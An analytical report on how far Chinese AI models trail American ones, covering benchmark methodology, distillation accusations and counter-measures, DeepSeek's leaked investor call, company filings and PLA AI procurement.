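| CAISI | V4-Pro and American models | May 2026 | About 8 |
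| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models | 2026 | 8–10 private, 4–6 public |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, ECI | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 (trend: 6.1) |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 (trend: 2.9) |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, hacking only | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Mozilla | Open models and the frontier | September 2026 | About 4 |
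| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking only | November 2026 | 6–7 |

The table can't show whether China is catching up, because its rows differ in their rules, models and tests. Measuring a trend requires applying one method repeatedly, as UK AISI and the WeirdML team both did. UK AISI found that the gap narrowed between 2025 and July 2026, while the WeirdML team found that it has grown since R1 came out in January 2025. Both could be right, because UK AISI measured hacking and the WeirdML team measured general ability.

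Comparing open models with closed ones has also been a reasonable substitute for comparing Chinese models with American ones, but that may change. Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed, so a study of open models would miss it.

### Why percentages mislead

Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in 2026. The figure comes from a ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

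The division is meaningless because the scale has no true zero. The ranking's designers could have subtracted 1,000 from every score without changing any prediction. The two models would then have scored 503 and 464, a lead of 8.4%. Adding 1,000 instead would have made the lead 1.6%. CAISI's scale also has no true zero, and dividing the scores there would give GPT-5.5 a 58% lead over V4-Pro.

Only the difference between scores is meaningful on such scales. The ranking's points work like CAISI's, so a lead of 39 points means odds of 1.25 to 1, or that people preferred the American model's answer about 56% of the time. This result is informative about ordinary conversation but shows little about hard tasks, because when both models can answer a question well, voters are choosing between two good answers.

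Scores out of 100 do have a true zero, but percentage gaps between them can still mislead. On LiveBench, which covers subjects such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the news company, called this a 3% gap in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. The gap had been 9% in May and, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), 6% in June. But V4.1-Flash still lost 14% more points than Anthropic's model (18.9 against 16.6). The difference can be extreme near the top of a scale, where a model that scores 96 is 3% behind one that scores 99 but makes four times as many mistakes.

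The same Chinese model was much further behind on the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced the index's fifth version on 27 October. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave an updated V4.1-Flash 32 points and Claude Opus 5.5, the leader at the time, 58. Calculated the same way as LiveBench's 3%, the gap was 45%.

Kimi K3.1 Pro did better, with 46 points. By November it had 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, as Tom's Hardware reported. Two changes produced this 18-point gap. The best open model was only 3 points behind in the previous version of the index, but 12 behind in the new one. Newer American models then raised the top score from Opus 5.5's 58 to the 65 that PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported for Fable 5.2. Half of the 18 points therefore come from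 the change of test in late October, not from any decline in Chinese models.

The new index is harder. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score, and 60% of the total comes from tasks whose questions or answers are private. The index includes FrontierCode 2.0, a set of programming tasks in which a model scores nothing if its work fails any essential check. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of scientific research tasks, a model also has to pass every test. This scoring magnifies small differences between models. If a task has ten independent checks, a model that passes each one 95% of the time completes about 60% of the tasks, while one that passes each 90% of the time completes about 35%.

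Kimi K3.1 Pro's results were uneven:

| Benchmark | Status in the new index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kept | 67% | 67% (K3.1 Pro itself) |
| CritPt v2, hard questions (physics) | Upgraded | 45% | 72% |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | Upgraded | 37% | 68% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | New | 34% | 63% |

K3.1 Pro led on a test that Artificial Analysis had kept and was far behind on the new or upgraded ones. This is consistent with developers tuning models to familiar tests, but the newer tests also cover different things, and their harder questions would have widened the gap even without tuning.

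There is no correct way to weight the benchmarks in either version of the index. scaling01 criticised the version used in July because 58% of it was short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. It also ignored how hard each benchmark was. That version put K3 about one and a half months behind, compared with about five months on the ECI. scaling01 still considered the July version a good guide to everyday usefulness.

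Scores also depend on how much computing the tester allows. Opus 5.5 scored 58 points at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, where each task cost about a tenth as much. V4.1-Flash scored 32 at its highest setting. The American model's lead is therefore 26 points when both models run at full effort, but only 3 points for a customer who runs Opus 5.5 at its lowest setting.

### Limits of counting in months

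Months are easier to interpret than percentages, but a gap in months depends on when companies release their models. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held the top ECI score for roughly a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. While GPT-4 led, a Chinese model that scored slightly below it counted as level with much older models, so a small improvement could close a gap of more than a year.

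Comparing release dates also misses models that companies hold back. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited its release to trusted defenders of important software (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic's staff had been using a version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. OpenAI likewise offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers. An index that needs many public results may omit such models, and Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap for this reason.

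A held-back model affects some measures of the gap but not others. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI, while K3 had about 155.5. Leaving Mythos out does not change K3's lag of about five months, because that lag depends on the older American models closest to K3, but it greatly changes the estimate of when China will match the best American model. scaling01's trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The 90% interval is roughly 9 to 14 months and covers only the uncertainty in the Chinese trend, not in Mythos's estimated score.

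The "five months" is measured back to when American models were as good as K3, while the "11 months" is a forecast of when a Chinese model will be as good as Mythos. Chinese models could reach 161 much sooner if K3 marks the start of faster progress.

Benchmarks also become less informative once the best models can solve nearly every task, because weaker models then catch up on the test even if they have not caught up in ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, therefore divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different benchmarks for each. They find that a closed model takes the lead at the start of each era, and that the time open models take to match it has halved from each era to the next.

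That finding is compatible with a growing gap. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to match the first leading model of an era, and by then closed developers may have released several better ones. The halving also rests on only three eras, and the researchers chose which models and benchmarks represented each.

A gap that stays constant in months can still grow in ability. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did over the previous two years. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a seven-month lag equals about 8 points, compared with about 4 at the earlier rate.

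scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks AI models can handle doubles about every four months. Length here means how long a task would take a person, and a model can handle a task if it succeeds half the time. A model eight months behind can then handle tasks a quarter as long as the leader's. If the leader goes from four-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks, the follower goes from one-hour tasks to 10-hour tasks, and the difference grows from three hours of work to 30 even though the gap is still eight months.

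## Distillation and what a test score says about a laboratory

A lag in months compares models, but forecasters usually want to know what laboratories can do, such as whether Moonshot could have built Kimi K3 without American help and how soon it could build something better. Distillation makes this hard to infer from a test score. A student model trained on the answers of a stronger teacher model can score nearly as well as the teacher on many tests, even if the student's developer could not have reached that level alone.

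How Moonshot made K3 matters a great deal to a government that wants to know what Chinese laboratories would do if they lost access to American models. For some other purposes it makes no difference, since a hacker who downloads K3, for example, gets the same tool either way.

### The accusations

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. On 23 February Anthropic published the first detailed numbers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China.

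In June Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, named seven Chinese firms, including, for the first time, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

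| Firm | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | 13 million | – |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba, June count | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba, September count | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
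| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The totals cover periods of different lengths. DeepSeek's total of 12.1 million is about half of Moonshot's 23 million, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic may have chosen the shorter periods because activity was high during them.

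Anthropic's two counts of Alibaba's exchanges with Claude overlap. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, an average of 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its use of Claude around the time Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more accounts to Alibaba.

Anthropic said it had identified the firms named in its February statement with high confidence, using IP addresses and request metadata. By its account, it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. The records are private, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic, which competes with these firms and campaigns for tighter export controls.

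Anthropic can count exchanges precisely, but it knows less about what the firms did with the answers. It says Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with research and infrastructure. These accounts therefore probably produced far fewer training examples than exchanges. But the counts leave out transcripts that firms bought from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which gave Anthropic an unusually close view of its work.

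Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. It says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests over ten days. If that is right, somebody testing Kimi through Moonshot's online service could have been scoring Claude for part of the test. Testers can avoid this problem by running the downloaded weights.

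US officials have made stronger claims with less detail. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, to develop K3. He also said Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips, as reported in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

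The most open evidence that Chinese developers distil American models comes from their own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents for a story that NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2025 to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. These projects were far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges.

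### The replies

Moonshot says that K3's performance came from its own changes to the model's architecture. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked Kratsios by pointing out that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched about two weeks later. This is a good answer to Kratsios, because Moonshot could hardly have pre-trained, tuned and tested a model of K3's size in two weeks, though it might have had time for a last round of tuning on Fable's answers.

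Xian's reply does not address Anthropic's accusation that Moonshot collected answers from Anthropic's older Opus models. The only attempt to distill Fable that Anthropic described in September was by Z.ai, which gave up because of Fable's safeguards against hacking requests. Anthropic's account therefore supports the general accusation against Moonshot, but not the specific one about Fable.

Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, attributed the accusations to American "hegemony anxiety". He gave the interview in June, before Anthropic named SenseTime.

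China's government also rejects the accusations and says American firms do the same, according to C4ISRNET's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). In one example, the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

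Several AI experts told Kratsios that a model's output is not copyrighted, so training on it isn't intellectual property theft. They may be right about the law, but a test score is just as hard to interpret whether or not the distillation was legal.

### What a student can learn

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up. It found that training on the leaders' outputs helps such laboratories more than inventing or copying methods does.

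Distillation can work with very little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax obtained perhaps 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February come to 1.5 billion tokens, and the 12.1 million in July come to 121 billion, about 0.4% of V4-Pro's 33 trillion pre-training tokens. Distilled data mostly goes into post-training, where a few billion well-chosen tokens can change a model a great deal.

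R1's students show what gets lost as the student shrinks. AIME and MATH consist of competition mathematics, and GPQA of science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
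| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 scored 86% as high as R1 on MATH but did little better than chance on GPQA, where guessing among four options scores 25% on average. Small models have less room to store facts. An outsider who saw only the MATH scores would greatly overrate the distilled model. Size is less of a limit for K3, which has nearly three times as many active parameters as R1.

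The students needed several times less pre-training computation than ordinary models to reach a given GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less to reach a given MATH score. Epoch AI doubts that the MATH figure is a good guide to general ability. It looked for broader evidence in Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it cut the number of tokens needed by at most a factor of six.

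Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make computing go several times further but probably cannot close a tenfold gap. If the saving were threefold, a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' computing would perform like one with about a third. It would still need its own reinforcement learning, because a model learns to carry out long tasks largely through its own trial and error. A laboratory also cannot distil a model that the leaders keep to themselves.

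That estimate fits poorly with the strongest American claims. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic's claim in February that the progress depends "in significant part" on American models is easier to defend. Only the laboratories could measure the effect properly, by training the same model with and without the distilled data.

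### Kimi K3's uneven scores

K3 was close to the American frontier in general ability when it came out, but its ExploitBench score was less than half that of the strongest American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the difference. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so training data collected from Claude would contain plenty of programming but very little hacking. The testers also ran the American models with their outer safeguards off, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have reached.

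Anthropic's research makes this explanation less convincing. It found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous cyber and biological abilities even when the exchanges used to train it contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic did not publish the size of the gain, but if it is large, distillation should have raised K3's hacking score too.

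A second difficulty is that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did much better at hacking than K3, and Anthropic says Z.ai prepared it by writing hacking challenges and collecting answers to them from another American laboratory's models. If both K3's weak score and GLM-5.3's strong one are signs of distillation, outsiders can't use the hacking score to tell whether a laboratory distilled.

Ordinary commercial priorities would produce the same uneven profile. Moonshot sells coding help and office agents, and has little reason to train K3 to attack browsers. American models are uneven too, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each did best on one of CAISI's hacking tests. The best case for inferring distillation from a profile is probably DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Its scores closely matched those of GPT-5.4 mini, and Epoch AI describes OpenAI's mini models as distilled from larger ones. But cheaper models may do worst on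 the hardest tests whether or not they are distilled.

K3's statements about its identity are no clearer. In its July report on Kimi K3, the Russian news site The Insider described a widely shared screenshot in which the model called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, then found that it did so in a significant share of answers. Moonshot may have trained K3 on Claude's answers, or K3 may have learned to do so from the many Claude transcripts on the web. If Moonshot was relaying requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some of those answers may have come from Claude itself. Outsiders could not rule that out at the time because Moonshot had not yet released the weights.

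A test score is better evidence of a laboratory's own ability when its model beats every model it could have been distilled from. Moonshot could not have put Kimi K3.1 Pro at the top of Terminal-Bench 4.0 through distillation alone, although distillation may have given the model a better starting point.

### The protections of autumn 2026

On 12 October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extracted by a factor of 10 to 100, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. In September CISA, the NSA and the FBI had advised American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. A developer could then train on damaged data without knowing it.

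This resembles a natural experiment. If Chinese laboratories relied heavily on American models as teachers, they should slow down after losing access, and the first reports suggest that some have. According to an anonymous source in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but had not done so late in the month, partly because of the safeguards. Another source said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with the same problem.

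However, GLM-5.5 is also a fourfold jump in size, which can delay a release regardless of what Anthropic does. The American rule on rented chips from November complicates the picture more. Moonshot rents most of its training capacity, preferably abroad. If it loses all of that capacity, it expects the usual six months between major releases to become twelve or more, which could push Kimi K4 to mid-2027. A late K4 would therefore be poor evidence that Moonshot depends on distillation, since a loss of chips could also explain the delay.

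The timing may help to separate the two causes. The rule gives existing rentals until mid-February 2027, so the safeguards began to take effect at least three months before it can end most of them. A slowdown in that window would point more towards distillation. The test would still be imperfect because Nvidia's own limits on Chinese customers came earlier, and Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia in November.

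Comparing firms would be more informative than watching the average gap. ByteDance rents a lot of computing abroad, but neither Anthropic nor the US agencies have accused it of distillation. If it slowed as much as Moonshot, chips would be the likelier cause. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips and has been accused of distilling since 2024. If it slowed and ByteDance didn't, that would point to the safeguards against distillation. But ByteDance may be distilling without having been caught, and its progress is harder to measure because it keeps its largest models private.

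Even a slowdown that clearly came from the safeguards would not prove that Chinese laboratories can't reach the frontier alone. A developer that has relied on Claude to write and grade its training tasks needs time to build replacements, and may then progress as fast as before. Steady progress would also be ambiguous for a while, because the laboratories can keep training on answers they have already saved and on answers from American models with weaker protection.

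## Company statements, filings and leaks

In April 2026 DeepSeek said publicly that it was three to six months behind the frontier. Four weeks later, if a leaked transcript is accurate, its founder Liang Wenfeng told investors that it was 12 to 18 months behind. He was speaking privately to people whose money would buy chips, so he had a reason to stress how much a chip shortage was holding the company back. Analysts who use such statements therefore ask whom the speaker was addressing, what the speaker stood to gain and whether other evidence supports the claim.

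### The transcript and its status

On 20 May Liang spent nearly four hours on a video call with investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. The host asked them not to pass on figures such as the number of chips. In July a Chinese text of the call spread on websites and WeChat. Some of the first posts soon disappeared, but copies and translations were already circulating, according to *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (Spider's Web, 2026).

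DeepSeek has not publicly authenticated the transcript. It reads like the uncorrected output of speech-recognition software, and some errors change the meaning. One investor asks about catching up with "MILES" and reaching "Office" and "MIS" level. These are almost certainly Anthropic's Opus and Mythos, since another investor asks about "O4.7" and Opus 4.7 was a current model. The Low Down, a newsletter that published a translation, instead explained "MILES" as DeepSeek's own training software. If the names do refer to Opus and Mythos, Liang called matching Opus a fairly certain goal and matching Mythos only a hope. Numbers can also be wrong. In one passage Liang plans models with 156 billion or 255 billion active parameters, but an investor later repeats the range as 150 to 250 billion.

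The leaked text probably wasn't invented. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported Liang's main message to investors on 22 May, two months before the leak. In it, Liang also expects DeepSeek's next release around the end of June, but the company updated V4-Flash on 31 July. Someone making up the text in July would have had little reason to include a forecast that had already failed. Some figures could still have been misheard or altered.

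Nobody has established who leaked the talk. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 reported suspicions that investors had spread it to promote DeepSeek's second funding round. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* asked instead who in the audience wanted to find fault with Liang's plans.

*DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had told investors it would not sign the second round as planned, partly because the leak had frustrated Liang. A DeepSeek insider told Sina Tech that such reports were not credible. But the round restarted in August with a target of 50 billion yuan, according to *China's DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* (Zhang, 2026). By November it had closed at a reported 105 billion yuan.

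### Checking what Liang said about computing

Liang puts DeepSeek's computing at about 20,000 "H-equivalents", most delivered in the previous month or two. It is unclear which chip "H" refers to. HK01 took it to mean H100s, while Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, mentioned only Nvidia's H series. If Liang meant H20s, the total would be only 3,000 H100-equivalents.

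The H100 reading fits Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, which in early 2025 put the company's chip stock at around 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s, or about 6,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips could have pre-trained V4-Pro in about eight weeks at the speed V3's chips reached. On this reading, some 14,000 of the 20,000 would have been acquired since then. SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.6 billion in server spending is harder to reconcile with Liang's account. At $40,000 per chip, servers included, that sum would have bought 40,000 chips by January 2025, though many could have been slow H20s.

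Liang also says that DeepSeek built all its clusters itself. *510亿元！DeepSeek融资消息引关注，梁文锋为何选择了他们？* (叶, 2026) quoted someone in the chip-rental business who said that DeepSeek still rented most of its computing. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek owned some servers but installed them in other companies' buildings, or if Liang was describing only its training clusters. The same article reported that DeepSeek had been advertising for data-centre staff in Ulanqab since April, which supports the claim that it is building its own.

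The most sensitive remark is that DeepSeek needs Huawei's chips less than the big internet companies do because it can buy some "non-compliant" ones. This admission deserves more weight than a boast because it could expose DeepSeek to American penalties. But it is a single phrase in an uncorrected text, and the participants in the early 2025 discussion had said that DeepSeek bought no such chips.

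Liang is inconsistent about the gap with American laboratories. In one answer he puts it at 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months and two years. Elsewhere he suggests that Chinese models might match foreign ones within the year. Yicai reported only the 12 to 18 months. That estimate is too long for the American models available in spring 2026, which were about seven or eight months ahead. It is more reasonable for Mythos, which scaling01 expected Chinese models to match 9 to 14 months after its announcement. Liang does say that DeepSeek is far behind a larger, unreleased American model.

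Liang also says that DeepSeek gets its results with a twentieth of the Americans' computing. If he meant whole fleets, he understated the difference, because 20,000 H100-equivalents are less than 2% of the June estimate for Colossus 2 alone. Money was not the main limit. Liang says he would gladly spend the whole first funding round, about 50 billion yuan, on Nvidia chips within six months, but that managing to spend 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in 2026 would be an excellent result.

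### Four Huawei chips for one of Nvidia's

Liang equated DeepSeek's allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips, which he identified as Ascend 950s, with 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham tested the ratio against Nvidia's GB300 and found that it depends on the work:

| Measure | Ascend chips per Nvidia GB300 | What 16,000 Ascends equal |
|---|---|---|
| Memory size and speed | About 2 | 8,000 |
| Arithmetic in the same number format | About 5 | 3,200 |
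| Running finished models | 3–5 | 3,200–5,300 |
| Training large models | 8–10 | 1,600–2,000 |

Liang's ratio is reasonable for running models. Cunningham's model gives slightly better figures for the newer 950DT, about three chips to one, with roughly the same energy use per token as the GB300. For training, Liang's ratio overstates what the Ascends can do by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

The arithmetic figure has some outside support. 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, reported that a Huawei system with 1,024 Ascend 950s reaches 1 EFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic. Each chip is therefore about half as fast as an H100, which agrees with Epoch AI. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so it matches about five Ascends. All these figures are peak speeds that ultimately come from the manufacturers.

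Liang uses the ratio for training too. He says a model with 800 billion active parameters, the size he attributes to the largest American ones, would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. Pre-training such a model on 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.7×10²⁶ FLOP. At the speeds Cunningham assumes, the Nvidia chips could in theory finish in about 35 days, so Liang's figure for them is plausible. The Huawei chips would need about 86 days. Finishing in 35 days would take roughly 500,000 of them, a third of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

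DeepSeek has reasons to speak well of Huawei, which is a partner and a supplier of scarce chips. But Liang told investors that 16,000 Ascends were too few to train its next generation of models, and that he was buying them mainly to help Huawei improve its software.

### What filings add

Directors and sponsors are liable for false statements in a prospectus, and accountants audit the company's figures. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, as Fortune (2026) noted. Their prospectuses publish the kind of company figures that the host of Liang's call had asked investors to keep private:

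| | Z.ai, January–June 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million yuan (about $27 million) | $53 million |
| Research and development | 1.6 billion yuan (about $220 million) | $180 million |
| Loss | 2.4 billion yuan (about $330 million) | $512 million |
| Staff | Under 900 | 385 |

Most of MiniMax's loss was an accounting charge for the rising value of its investors' preference shares. Without that and a few smaller items, it lost $186 million.

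Z.ai's filing reported research costs that included about 1.15 billion yuan for computing. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 80 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 18,000 chips running around the clock for six months and nearly thirty times what DeepSeek reported for V3's final run. The total doesn't show which chips Z.ai used, but it limits how much computing the company could have bought.

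Anthropic spends more than ten times as much on computing as the two companies, and Epoch AI found an even wider gap between them and OpenAI. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue is a better guide to what companies can afford than to how much people use their models. For example, DeepSeek could double its prices without losing much business, according to Liang.

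Without a filing, outsiders can easily misread a company's income. In February 2025 DeepSeek published a theoretical one-day income of $562,027, which assumed it had charged R1's full price for every token. ChinaTalk described this as what R1 earned on an average day, which would come to $205 million a year. The Information later reported revenue of about $71 million for the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times the total for 2025. That implies DeepSeek's 2025 revenue was about $7 million, or about 3% of the $205 million.

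Even the leaked revenue figures need checking against each other. The Information had reported in July that DeepSeek's annualised revenue was nearly $500 million. If that was the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, DeepSeek took in about $40 million that month, well over half of the seven-month total. That is possible for a company growing so quickly, but it makes the annualised figure a poor guide to what DeepSeek had earned.

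Filings also have weaknesses. The first version of a Hong Kong listing application is a draft, and the exchange takes no responsibility for its accuracy, according to the cover of SiliconFlow's application. Much of the market data comes from consultants whom the applicant pays. One supplier of AI computing equipment paid Frost & Sullivan 600,000 yuan for its industry report. The audited accounts are much stronger evidence than the market-share figures in the same filing.

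Shanghai's listing process could reveal more, because the exchange questions applicants in writing and publishes their answers. The chip designer Enflame filed its reply in April 2026 together with its sponsor, lawyers and auditor. DeepSeek is considering a Shanghai listing in 2027, so it may have to answer questions about its chips and costs.

### Modest and boastful claims

Chinese AI leaders made several claims in 2025 and 2026 that outsiders can now check:

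| Date | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Xu Zhijun of Huawei: its single chips trail Nvidia's | Correct |
| September 2025 | Xu: Huawei's system of 8,192 chips will beat Nvidia's planned 2027 system | Plausible only because Huawei links far more chips |
| Early 2026 | Tang Jie of Z.ai: the gap with America may be widening | Supported by general tests, but not by UK AISI's hacking tests |
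| April 2026 | DeepSeek: three to six months behind | Fits public benchmarks, too short for private ones |
| May 2026 | Liang: 12 to 18 months behind | Too long for released models, reasonable for Mythos |
| May 2026 | Liang: Chinese models may match foreign ones this year | Not on the main private index by November |

明敏 (2025) reported both of Xu's claims from the same Huawei event. Xu was right that the single chip was weak, but admitted it as part of a sales pitch for the larger system.

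In this small sample, the modest claims were more accurate than the boastful ones, although Liang's estimate of 12 to 18 months was too pessimistic for released models. Modest speakers can have motives too. Liang wanted investors to pay for chips, and Tang's company had just sold shares to pay for research. Claims are more convincing when they go against the speaker's interests, as Liang's remark about non-compliant chips did, or when an auditor has checked them.

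Beijing may also limit what Chinese researchers can tell foreigners. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. The report relied on unnamed sources and described advice rather than a formal ban. If researchers follow that advice, foreigners lose many of the informal conversations in which they could check a company's public claims.

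## Military use and unreleased models

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) does not publish accounts of how it uses AI. Most outside studies start from PLA units' advertisements for suppliers and from military researchers' papers and patent filings. In estimating China's demand for chips, ChinaTalk's Corvino wrote that military use "leaves essentially no public trace", which may be true of the computing itself.

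### What the purchase notices contain

The largest study is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from the Georgetown research centre CSET. It covers more than 9,000 AI-related purchase notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Units wanted software to predict unrest from news and social media, find American ships and submarines, jam satellite signals, and make or detect deepfakes. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Most budgets were small, deadlines were often three to six months away, and none of the notices was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think many of the projects were prototypes or trial purchases, and that the PLA probably expected little of each.

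The number of notices depends heavily on what counts as AI. CSET included virtual-reality equipment, data management and smart manufacturing. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) found 1,617 tenders by searching more than 850,000 PLA purchasing records since 2020 for two Chinese keywords meaning "smart" and "intelligence". That is about 300 a year, compared with CSET's 4,500.

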